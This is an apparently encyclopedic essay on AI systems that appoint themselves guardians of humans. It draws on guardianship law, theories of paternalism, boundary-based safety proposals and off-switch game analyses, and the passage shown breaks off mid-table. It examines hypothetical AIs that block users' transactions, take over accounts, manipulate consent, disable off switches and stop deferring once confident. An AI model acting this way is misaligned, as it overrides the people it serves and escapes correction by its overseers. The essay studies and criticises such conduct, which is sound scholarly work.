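# AI Systems That Appoint Themselves Guardians of Humans

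## What guardianship is and what it means to assume it unasked

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court gives one person, the guardian, the power to make decisions for another, the ward, who cannot make them. Parents hold much the same power over young children without going to court. The law treats guardianship of adults as a last resort, because a ward can lose the right to choose a home, refuse a treatment or spend money.

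A self-appointed guardian is an agent that takes a guardian's powers because it has itself concluded that others cannot decide for themselves. Relatives, doctors and governments have all done this at times. The worry about artificial intelligence is that a capable system might conclude that its judgement is better than that of the people it serves and start overriding their choices for their own good. Such a system could be friendly, and even right about the choices, but knowing better would not by itself entitle it to take charge.

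### Guardians, wards and capacity

The Washington State Legislature's *Definitions* reserve "guardian" for someone a court appoints to make decisions about a person's personal affairs, and "conservator" for someone it appoints to make decisions about property and money. This legal usage is narrower than everyday speech, which uses "guardian" for both. In either role a court makes the appointment, so nobody becomes a guardian just by deciding that someone else needs one.

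In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states, approved a new guardianship act that replaced the old-fashioned word "ward" with phrases such as "adult subject to guardianship", according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *New Uniform Act Boosts Guardianship Reform*. The drafters wanted language that put the person first. "Ward" is still the blunter term for the status that a self-appointed guardian imposes.

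Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision well enough to be entitled to make it. It is judged separately for each decision, so a person may have the capacity to choose a meal but not to choose between two operations. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that a person has capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed, and an unwise decision is not enough by itself to show incapacity. Under the sections of the act that vLex reproduces, a person's age or appearance is not enough either.

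The test in the Washington State Legislature's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult* (2023) is whether someone can, with support if needed, take in and evaluate information and make or communicate decisions. Eccentricity, poverty or a medical diagnosis alone cannot justify an appointment. All of these tests assess how a person handles a decision, not whether a better-informed observer would have made a different one, so an ordinary adult who chooses badly passes.

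### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, splits this into three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
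- X does so without Y's consent; and
- X does so only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Interference includes force, lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens this condition to any interference with someone's decision-making. A person who doesn't know about the interference hasn't consented to it, even if they never refused. Dworkin wonders whether it is too strict to require that the interferer act only for the person's good, because people often interfere for several reasons at once.

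Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified, and the main division is between soft and hard views. In the standard case, from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody can make him understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. According to Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998), the soft view allows interference only when the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way".

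The line between soft and hard paternalism can shift. Thaddeus Pope argues that Joel Feinberg, the leading writer on the subject, defined soft paternalism so broadly that it covered interference that was actually hard paternalism. A machine could broaden the definition much further. If a choice counts as informed only when the chooser knows what the machine knows, hardly any human choice is informed, and the machine can describe almost all of its interference as soft.

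Mill also thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so, whereas with a child the burden of proof falls on whoever objects. A finding of incompetence matters so much in practice because it puts an adult in the child's position, having to argue for freedoms that other adults have by default.

### Five steps to guardianship

An AI system that makes itself a guardian goes through five steps, although the people around it may notice only the intervention.

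1. The system finds that it judges better. Its own estimate of what would be good for someone differs from that person's, and it has grounds to trust its own more. It may be correct. The open question concerns deference, which means leaving the decision to a human even when the machine's own estimate favours another choice. When, if ever, should a machine that doubts human judgement stop deferring, and what do present systems do when they think a user is mistaken?
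2. It concludes that the human is incompetent. A competence gap, the difference in ability between the one who would intervene and the one whose choice is at stake, has become a verdict on one of the two. Does that verdict rest on a fixed standard that most adults meet, or on their distance from a cleverer mind? On the second reading every adult eventually fails, without having changed at all.
3. It takes the power to decide. Nobody has appointed it and the person has not agreed. Even a sound finding of incompetence leaves open who should decide instead, so this step raises the question of where authority comes from and whether superior knowledge can supply it.
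4. It intervenes. Here the questions are mostly about degree. Would a less restrictive alternative, a way of meeting the person's need that takes away fewer rights than guardianship does, have been enough? And does the protection leave the person less able to decide next time?
5. It keeps the power. The danger passes or the person recovers, and the control stays where it is. Who reviews a guardian, and who can remove one that sincerely believes the ward still needs it?

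Believing oneself the better judge of a matter is different from believing the other person incompetent, though the difference is easy to miss. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, holds that a paternalist must believe her judgement is better than the other person's, since otherwise there would be no sense in substituting it. But she may believe this about money and not about diet, and she need not think the other person incompetent. In Cholbi's example, a merely competent manager of money could act paternalistically towards a complete novice, and a financial expert could do so towards both of them. Adding an AI system with better judgement than the expert's would not show that any of the three had lost the ability to run their own affairs.

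### A loan to a friend

Suppose an AI assistant manages the bank account of a retired man in his late seventies. He has allowed it to pay his bills and to move money when he tells it to. He has $80,000 in savings, and he tells the assistant to send $60,000 to an old friend as a loan to keep the friend's shop open. The assistant estimates a two-in-three chance that he will never get the money back. Suppose the estimate is sound.

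The assistant can warn him by giving him the estimate and the reasons, and perhaps suggest a smaller sum or a written agreement. If he still wants to send the money, it sends it. This is usually not paternalism. As Cholbi explains, sincerely trying to persuade someone with reasons expresses at least minimal confidence in that person's ability to respond to them. But Cholbi, drawing on the philosopher George Tsai, adds that flooding a person with reasons while pressing for a quick answer can stop him from thinking the matter through for himself. An assistant that produces a new argument every ten minutes until he gives in is doing more than warning him.

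The assistant can delay the transfer. The money is his, so a two-day hold restricts him, but it resembles the bridge case if the assistant uses the time to find out whether he knows about the friend's debts, whether the request really came from the friend, and whether someone is pressuring him. He might also talk the loan over with a daughter or a neighbour of his choosing. This is supported decision-making, in which a person gets help understanding and communicating a decision but still makes it himself. Once it is clear that he understands and is acting freely, the soft paternalist has no more reason to wait, and a longer hold amounts to blocking the transfer. If he had asked for a two-day hold on large payments when he set up the account, the hold would not be paternalistic, because he would have consented to it.

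The assistant can block the transfer. If it declines to send the money, he loses its help but can still go to the bank and send it himself. If it cancels the payment he makes at the counter, it has decided for him. The kind of paternalism also depends on his aims. He may be counting on repayment to cover next winter's heating, in which case the assistant is protecting one of his own aims from a factual mistake, which Dworkin would call weak paternalism. Or he may know that the money could vanish, and care more about keeping the shop open than about keeping his savings. Then the assistant is overruling his values, which is strong paternalism, and because he understands what he is doing, it is also hard paternalism.

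Courts can order similarly limited interventions. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Basis for protective arrangement instead of conservatorship for adult or minor*, a judge may invalidate a single transaction without giving anyone control of the whole account, but only after finding that the adult cannot manage his finances even with support and that nothing less restrictive would meet his needs. The judge may also bar a particular person, such as the old friend, from the money if that person has used fraud, coercion or deception and poses a serious risk of substantial financial harm. This order requires no finding about the owner's capacity.

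Finally, the assistant can take over the account as a conservator would, changing the password, putting the man on a weekly allowance and approving each payment itself. In a case like his, the statute that FindLaw reproduces requires a limitation in his ability to handle information or decisions that leaves him unable to manage his finances even with help. It also requires a need for the appointment, such as preventing "significant dissipation" of his property. The 2017 uniform act, as NCEA explains, also rules out a conservatorship if something less restrictive would meet the person's needs. Lending out three quarters of his savings might well count as dissipation, but a man who understands the loan and can explain why he wants to make it does not have the required limitation, however large the likely loss. The takeover also extends far beyond the disputed loan to spending that nobody had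 questioned, such as groceries.

An assistant that handles his messages can also interfere less visibly. Cholbi divides rational agency into three powers: recognising that something is worth considering, choosing among the things one recognises, and carrying out the choice. Interfering with recognition is the most paternalistic, because it determines what the person can choose between. If the assistant filtered out the friend's request, the man would never learn that he had a decision to make. If it told him that the friend was certain to default, it would distort how he weighed the choice, but he would still know he had one. If it openly refused to pay, it would interfere only with his ability to act. On Cholbi's ranking, the refusal is less paternalistic than the exaggerated warning, even though it looks harsher. Cholbi allows that a less paternalistic act can still be morally worse overall.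 For example, tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse than lying to her about how it tastes.

### Sincere protection

A self-appointed guardian differs from a malicious system and from one with a hidden goal. A malicious assistant would try to make the man lose his money. An assistant with a hidden goal might be trying to control many people's accounts, and would talk about his welfare to hide that goal. If the man asked a self-appointed guardian why it had frozen his account, it would answer truthfully that it was protecting him. This can be true even if the system has no feelings, as long as it chooses the action based on its estimate of his welfare.

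Cholbi writes that paternalism is in an important sense "always well intentioned", and that paternalists can fail to notice that they are treating others as inferior. A search for deception or ill will could therefore find none. Motives can also be mixed, since a bank that would bear part of the loss has its own reason to stop the payment. Because a frozen account looks the same from outside whatever the motive, it seems better to ask what authority the system had before asking what it intended.

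Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) is an early statement of the idea. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". One of them asks Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, to sign over his property, and tells him that he has no real choice. Another stops him for running a red light and explains that humanoids are superior because they have tougher bodies, sharper senses and a single great brain that never sleeps. It asks him only to drive safely during the "temporary emergency", which will last until the humanoids' service is complete and they drive every car. The humanoids are telling the truth, and they do want people to be happy. Their directive includes obedience, but safety overrides it whenever the two conflict, and later in the story they operate on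 the brains of people who resist.

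## How rules that protect personal boundaries make room for guardians

The humanoids in Williamson's story follow a directive that covers everything that might harm anyone, so they can interfere in any part of life. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a much narrower instruction, under which an AI system would respect people's boundaries instead of learning everything they value. A boundary, or membrane, separates a person or other living system from its surroundings and channels influence in and out. Examples include skin, cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. This rule can still make room for guardians, even though it doesn't instruct the system to improve anyone's life. Nobody could live under the rule without exceptions, and one exception depends on deciding who is competent.

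### Measuring what gets in

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gave the idea a mathematical form. At each moment Critch divides the world into four parts:

- the viscera (V), meaning the inside of the living system, such as a person's organs and thoughts;
- the active boundary (A), the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as a moving hand;
- the passive boundary (P), the part that the surroundings mostly control, such as a retina with light falling on it; and
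- the environment (E), which is everything else.

To count as a living system, the inside and the boundary must together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. With a perfect boundary, the environment would affect the inside only through the passive part, and the inside would affect the environment only through the active part. Real boundaries leak. Critch calls the inward leak infiltration, and at a single moment t it equals

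I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. The terms before the semicolon are what an observer is trying to predict, the person's inside and active boundary a moment later. The term after it is the environment now. The terms behind the vertical bar are what the observer already knows, the person's inside and both parts of the boundary now. Infiltration is therefore how much looking at the outside world could improve a prediction of the person, even for an observer who already knew everything about them, including what was reaching their senses. Critch combines these values over time, for instance by averaging them. A mirror-image measure, exfiltration, covers information that leaks out of the inside without passing through the person's actions.

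Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin while someone sleeps and injects a sedative if it lands heads. Nothing in the sleeper's body or senses reveals the result beforehand, but a moment later the bloodstream does, so infiltration is one bit. If the machine instead reads the result aloud to someone awake, infiltration is zero, because the result reaches the ears before it reaches the mind.

Critch likes this measure because people who disagree about values can still agree on a count of bits. He also speculates that very different living systems would independently arrive at a norm of respecting boundaries, and suspects that someone could prove this as a theorem. The researcher Scott Garrabrant admired the post but doubted that a boundary splits neatly in two, since both sides, or neither, may control some parts of it.

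### A minimum morality

The software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wanted to build rules that protect personal boundaries into a powerful AI system. According to *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), he sought the smallest part of ethics that would keep humanity safe while people worked out the rest. "MVP" is a software term for a minimum viable product. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a set of features humans can understand, mostly prohibitions, would be enough to make survival very likely. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) gives his comparison with hearing, which is that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

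In 2022 davidad described a "night watchman", a single AI system strong enough to stop anyone from going to war. Its score would depend only on the worst-off citizen, judged by how far others had violated that citizen's boundaries and how far the citizen fell short of a basic share of natural resources. The watchman therefore could not make up for injuring one person by benefiting a million others. It could threaten force, and would defend the boundaries of aggressors too.

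Davidad himself said the rule could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because, as Kolly and Segerie quote him, "cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket", the statistical term for a boundary that screens one side off from the other. That is a lot to give up, since a system that could cure cancer would save a great many lives. But the rule that stops a system from reaching inside someone to remove a tumour also stops it from reaching inside to correct their judgement. Davidad hoped the prohibitions would keep people safe for a few weeks until someone found something better, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on them for decades could be risky.

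Davidad has since launched a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists him as its technical advisor. The programme's current thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is about verifying software, hardware and physical control systems, and contains no rule about personal boundaries. In *Dialogue*, an online debate, davidad argues that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". His opponent denies that anyone has yet discovered such a concept of goodness. If davidad is right, a system could act on its own understanding of goodness and treat the cancer, but it would no longer have the rule that kept it out of people's decisions.

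### Two exceptions

A surgeon's knife and an attacker's knife can carry the same amount of information from the outside world into a body. The formula does account for the patient's mind, since V is among the things the observer already knows, so an operation the patient expects may score a little lower. A beating the victim expects may also score lower, because predictability lowers the score with or without consent.

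A rule that protects personal boundaries needs an exception for consent, because a protector that blocks an intervention the person wants is already acting paternalistically. In a 2024 exchange about his aims, davidad gave the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour but could do nothing to stop an "overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking the blade.

Critch sketches such an exception. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each has a decision rule that determines its next inner state and action from the current state of its inside and boundary. If Alex leaves Bailey's rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch's larger idea, as davidad understood it, was a set of "boundary protocols" for safe interactions of this kind. Davidad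 thought these would be strictly better than his own version, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

A rule that requires consent does not work for a two-year-old who pulls away from a vaccination needle, because the child understands too little for consent or refusal to be what should settle the matter. A commenter on Critch's post asked when a growing child acquires full boundaries, at ten, fifteen or twenty, and what happens to the boundaries of someone who loses agency over years of dying. To handle such cases, the rule needs an exception for dependants that lets someone else consent for a person who cannot. Critch recommends the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics, as a guide to how a highly intelligent non-human institution (science) should treat people. The report calls for respect for autonomous people and special protection for those with diminished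 autonomy, so it too has to sort people into two groups.

Designers could leave this exception out if the rule only restrained the AI system itself. The system would never vaccinate a child, and parents and nurses would carry on as they do now. But an AI system that acts as a night watchman also stops people from crossing one another's boundaries. When it sees a nurse approach a struggling toddler with a needle, it must either intervene or accept that the toddler is a dependant and that the parent may decide. A system that does more to protect people from one another has to decide more often who is a dependant. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* itself objects to giving an AI system the task of minimising violations, but doesn't set out an alternative.

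With both exceptions in place, the rule forbids crossing a person's boundary without consent unless the person is unable to consent. Whoever decides who is unable to consent can therefore remove the protection. Suppose a man refuses a heart operation. The system calculates that anyone who understood the risks would accept, infers that he does not understand them, classifies him as a dependant and arranges the surgery. By its own interpretation, it has followed the rule. How well the rule protects people depends largely on whether the standard for judging someone unable to consent is fixed or rises with the intelligence of whoever applies it.

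The infiltration formula cannot settle this, because it has no term for who may classify a person as a dependant. The operation gets the same score whether the man is an independent adult or a dependant. Designers could require the system to treat every adult as capable unless a court had ruled otherwise, which would stop it from concluding that the man cannot decide for himself because it thinks he is wrong. But they would be taking that requirement from guardianship law, not from the measurement of information flow.

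### Consent when one side is far stronger

A capable system might not need the dependants exception if it could get people to agree to anything it planned. Infiltration counts only influence that bypasses the senses, so a lie that persuades the man to have the operation scores zero, as does hiding a doctor's letter that advises against it.

In *Consent across power differentials*, the AI researcher Ramana Kumar (2024) argues that the difficulty remains even when the stronger party is honest and caring. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. The babysitter wants to respect the child's wishes but has to choose the setting, and that choice largely determines what the child will wish for. Kumar concludes that any measure of respect for someone's wishes "is one you can manipulate (even inadvertently)". Kumar lists superior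 intelligence, speed, private knowledge, physical resources and the support of others as sources of this power.

Suppose an AI system knows that a patient would agree to an operation if asked after breakfast and refuse if asked late at night. The system has to ask at some time, so choosing the time amounts to choosing the answer. It could toss a coin to pick the time, but then the answer would depend on chance, when the purpose of consent is to let the patient decide.

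The weaker party can also distort the signs. A commenter on Kumar's post pointed out that powerful people have trouble avoiding sycophants even when they want to, because sycophants also try not to seem sycophantic. People who depend on an AI system for their income or medical care might likewise tell it what they think it wants to hear.

If a rule protecting personal boundaries makes an exception for dependants, declaring that nobody can validly consent to a much stronger party's proposal would backfire. Every adult would become a dependant as soon as a sufficiently powerful system came along. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa examine a similar move in sexual ethics, where a common explanation is that predatory relationships, such as those between professors and students, are wrong because the weaker person could not consent. They agree that these relationships are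 wrong but deny that they are always nonconsensual. If the same holds for AI systems, a system can act wrongly in how it obtains or uses a person's agreement even when that agreement is real. Designers can then restrict the system without declaring the person incompetent.

### Recourse, joint decisions and self-defence

Kumar thinks it is a mistake to treat consent as a single event. Respecting people includes leaving them room to change their minds and to act on things they could not have foreseen. This works best when a decision is reversible. The retired man with the bank assistant could agree to a weekly allowance and cancel it in a month, but a patient cannot reverse an amputation. People also need a way to complain that the system does not control, because a system that can influence their consent can also influence their complaints, or make sure that nobody thinks of complaining.

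People can lose their recourse against an AI system even if it never crosses their boundaries. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) imagined an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, although the system has crossed no one's boundary. The compilation's author replied that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But the system might never have made such a promise, and people who depended on it that much could not enforce one.

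Kumar's more ambitious suggestion is to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. Richard Healey (2022) gives some support for this by rejecting what he calls the gate opener model, on which consent is valuable mainly because it lets people control what others may do. A system can satisfy that model just by collecting permissions, so Healey's alternative, a relational model, suits joint decisions better. Kumar admits that the power difference will never disappear completely, and does not know how unequal parties could agree on a fair procedure.

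One commenter proposed that a superintelligence build an accurate model of the person, run it at the superintelligence's own scale and power, and negotiate with it as an equal. Another replied that some people are very hard to model and that what young children want is often indeterminate. A further problem is that the stronger party builds the model. If the model accepts the operation, the system has only predicted what an enhanced version of the patient would say, and the actual patient may still be refusing.

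Limiting what the stronger party knows might help more. A commenter compared this to children's privacy, since it is easier for a parent not to know something than to know it and not meddle. A babysitter who could not predict a child's reactions would have less power to steer them. A limit on Critch's exfiltration measure would rule out reading thoughts directly, but it would not stop a system from inferring them from speech and behaviour, which pass through the active boundary in the ordinary way. However, a system that knows very little about a patient will find it hard to tell whether the patient has understood the operation.

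People could also defend their own boundaries, perhaps with AI systems of their own. A patient would give the surgeon permission directly, and no guardian would have to interpret the patient's wishes. The computer security researcher Mark Miller, whose work the compilation describes, designs software in which a program can reach only the resources it has permission to use, with cryptography to enforce the limits. This could work well for a bank account, if the bank refused any change of ownership that the owner had not signed with a private key. Bodies have no equivalent protection, and self-defence in general fails when the attacker is much stronger. Someone with a powerful AI defender is again relying on a stronger party to interpret their wishes. A toddler can't defend a boundary or instruct a defender, so an adult has to do it for them, and someone has to decide who else is in the same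 position.

Another commenter on Kumar's post would accept a good deal of paternalism. The commenter argues that consent assumes each person is the best available judge of their own well-being, and that a superintelligence that truly cared about someone should keep them away from dangers too complex for them to understand. Kumar is wary of treating less capable people this way. A person who asks for such protection in advance has at least consented to it, as with a payment hold that the retired man had requested himself. But the request covers only that person, and the neighbours may prefer to judge the same dangers for themselves.

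## When a machine that doubts human judgement stops deferring

An AI system could let those neighbours judge for themselves by asking before it acts and accepting a refusal. But even a system whose only aim is to serve people may stop asking once it is sure enough of what is good for them and doubts their judgement. Researchers have studied this with a simple mathematical game in which the machine's only goal is to make things go well for one human.

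### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot with an off switch and a human who can press it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know exactly. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The human gets U, good or bad.
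- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A human who knows her own preferences and never makes mistakes will stop the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

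Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. This holds even for a very confident robot, though the benefit is smaller. If Rob's range runs from −10 to 90, so that it is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

The robot gains by waiting only because it can learn about U from the human's choice. If it believed the switch went off at random, it would have nothing to gain by waiting.

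### How human error changes the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because a toddler cannot tell good driving from bad. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because what matters is the ability to reason. A dependant in the game is therefore someone whose veto carries little information. The game has no fixed line between the toddler and everyone else, because people differ only in how often they get things wrong.

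For a human who makes random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, they derived a formula for how much better waiting is than the robot's next best option. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term, the benefit of asking, grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's real value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice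 depends on only five statistics.

A cruder version, with made-up numbers, gives a rule that anyone can check by hand. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human approves or vetoes wrongly with probability e in either case. Then

- acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1); and
- deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

In the second line, the first term comes from good actions that the human rightly approves and the second from bad ones that she wrongly approves. Deferring beats acting when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the machine's own chance of error, a machine that thinks an action is probably good will defer only if it thinks the human is less likely than the machine to be wrong. A machine that put its own accuracy at 99% would not defer to an adult who is right 98% of the time.

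The stakes also matter. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, the machine defers when (1 − p)(1 − e)L, the harm that the human would rightly prevent, exceeds peG, the benefit that she would wrongly turn down. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure, a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. Neth calculates that Rob stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer from Alice passes about 1.2%. If a bad action could do enormous damage, even a confident machine would have reason to ask. But a self-appointed guardian usually believes that its intervention will prevent a disaster, so it sees a wrongful veto as the worse mistake. The greater the disaster it expects to prevent, the lower the chance of human error at which it stops asking.

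Alice's answer could mislead Rob because of a bad connection, but also because she is lying, bargaining or deceiving herself. Neth argues that designers could not sensibly make a machine ignore these possibilities, because it needs to understand human psychology accurately to be useful. Deferring is also different from listening. If there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer is misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. A machine could go on consulting people long after their answers had stopped affecting its decisions.

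### An overconfident machine

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a machine is right 70% of the time but estimates that it is right 95% of the time, and that the human errs 15% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 4 on average, and deferring 5.5. Over 100 decisions, the machine takes 70 good actions and 30 bad ones, for a total of 400. If it had deferred, the human would have approved, on average, 59.5 of the good ones and 4.5 of the bad ones, for a total of 550.

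Some overconfidence would have been harmless. The human is right 85% of the time, so a machine that overstated its own accuracy as 84% would still have deferred.

If the machine really is right 95% of the time, though, deferring loses 1 point per decision. In medicine, that could mean deaths. Anyone who wants machines to defer regardless should admit that people will sometimes be worse off for it.

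The 95% comes from the machine's own judgement, so it cannot show that the judgement is sound. An overconfident machine would do the same calculation as an accurate one and get the same answer. An outsider could compare the machine's predictions with what happened, but a guardian's interventions tend to remove the evidence. If the retired man's assistant blocks the loan to his friend, nobody finds out whether the friend would have repaid it. Whether the loan would have been good for him also depends on what he values, and the assistant may be wrong about that. Even a well-founded 95% would only show which choice was better, and would not give the machine the right to make it.

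Neth raises a similar doubt about the machine's prior, meaning what it believed about people's preferences before it saw any evidence. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down everything people want, and an uncertain machine seemed to make that unnecessary. But if people can send misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and designers may find a correct prior just as hard to write. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident in the plan, and slightly unsure that it would understand people's answers, might carry it out without asking.

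Designers can't solve this just by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more likely to defer to humans but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What a disobedient robot gains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human values from her orders and may then do something other than what she ordered. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The paper defines the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward from the robot's own choice compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

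"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the human, making the best use of its evidence, does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better if the human is not perfectly rational. Its advantage is eventually largest with the humans who make the most mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are right.

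The gain can turn into a loss when the robot has the wrong model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human judged ten possible actions by ten features, which could stand for things like cost or comfort. When the robot's model left out some features, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. They call this "rebellion regret". Irrelevant extra features did much less harm, since they made the robot more obedient and it still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

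The retired man's assistant could make this mistake. If its model covers his savings and heating bills but not his friendships, no preference it can represent will explain why he wants to lend most of his money to a failing shop. The assistant will then attribute the request to bad judgement, when its model is actually missing something he values.

Misjudging how rational people are can also change what a robot does. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot that simply chooses the preferences that best fit a person's orders acts the same however error-prone it thinks the person is. The optimal robot also uses its prior beliefs about those preferences, and relies on them more when it thinks the orders are close to random. The design that performs best with a correct model is therefore more sensitive to errors in its estimate of human rationality, which is one reason to measure how rational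 current AI systems think people are.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether each one fit its model. If the orders often did not fit, the model was probably missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check might not help the retired man, because ten requests to pay the gas bill would not reveal that the assistant's model left out friendship. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err towards obedience.

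### Fully updated deference

A machine that starts out unsure lowers its estimate of its own chance of error as it watches people, while people keep making mistakes at about the same rate. Under the simple rule above, it stops deferring to someone who errs 15% of the time once it is more than 85% sure. If the person errs only 1% of the time, it stops once it is more than 99% sure.

If a machine defers only because people know something about their preferences that it doesn't, it can do better by learning everything it can from them and then acting alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that foresees this outcome also has a reason to stop people from switching it off in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn only from the human's decision. With other sources of information,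 it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as an attempt by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to convince CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, that its approach to safety won't work. It caricatures the danger as an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI might sincerely ask people about colours, but nothing they said would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

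Some researchers reply that a machine no longer needs correcting once it has correctly learned what people want, so it does no harm when it stops deferring. That seems right, but people want an off switch mainly in case the learning goes wrong. A machine with a mistaken model of what people want can become just as certain, and will then explain away any protest. If it is sure that a man who refuses a heart operation wants above all to live longer, it will assume he is refusing out of fear.

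It is also hard to keep a machine permanently uncertain about its goal. If the machine can work out the goal from people's behaviour, it eventually will. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, the machine has no reason to consult anyone, and it will average over the possible goals and act as though its goal were fixed. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a machine with a settled goal will treat the human power to overrule it purely as a drawback.

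A robot still seems to need uncertainty in order to defer, even if uncertainty isn't enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's preferences from 30 error-prone comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes the person liked better. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, but sometimes did when it also tracked how wrong that estimate might be. If asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain will not defer even to a perfectly rational human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach to a robot that can also block or cause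 its own shutdown.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers a more hopeful result for repeated interactions. It proves that an AI system cannot gain by acting more independently at the human's expense, as long as the designer has set the rewards and costs so that the two gain and lose together. A guardian that misunderstands someone's interests would not meet that condition.

### When each side knows something the other does not

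A machine can have reason to act alone even if the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant helping someone delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

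| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

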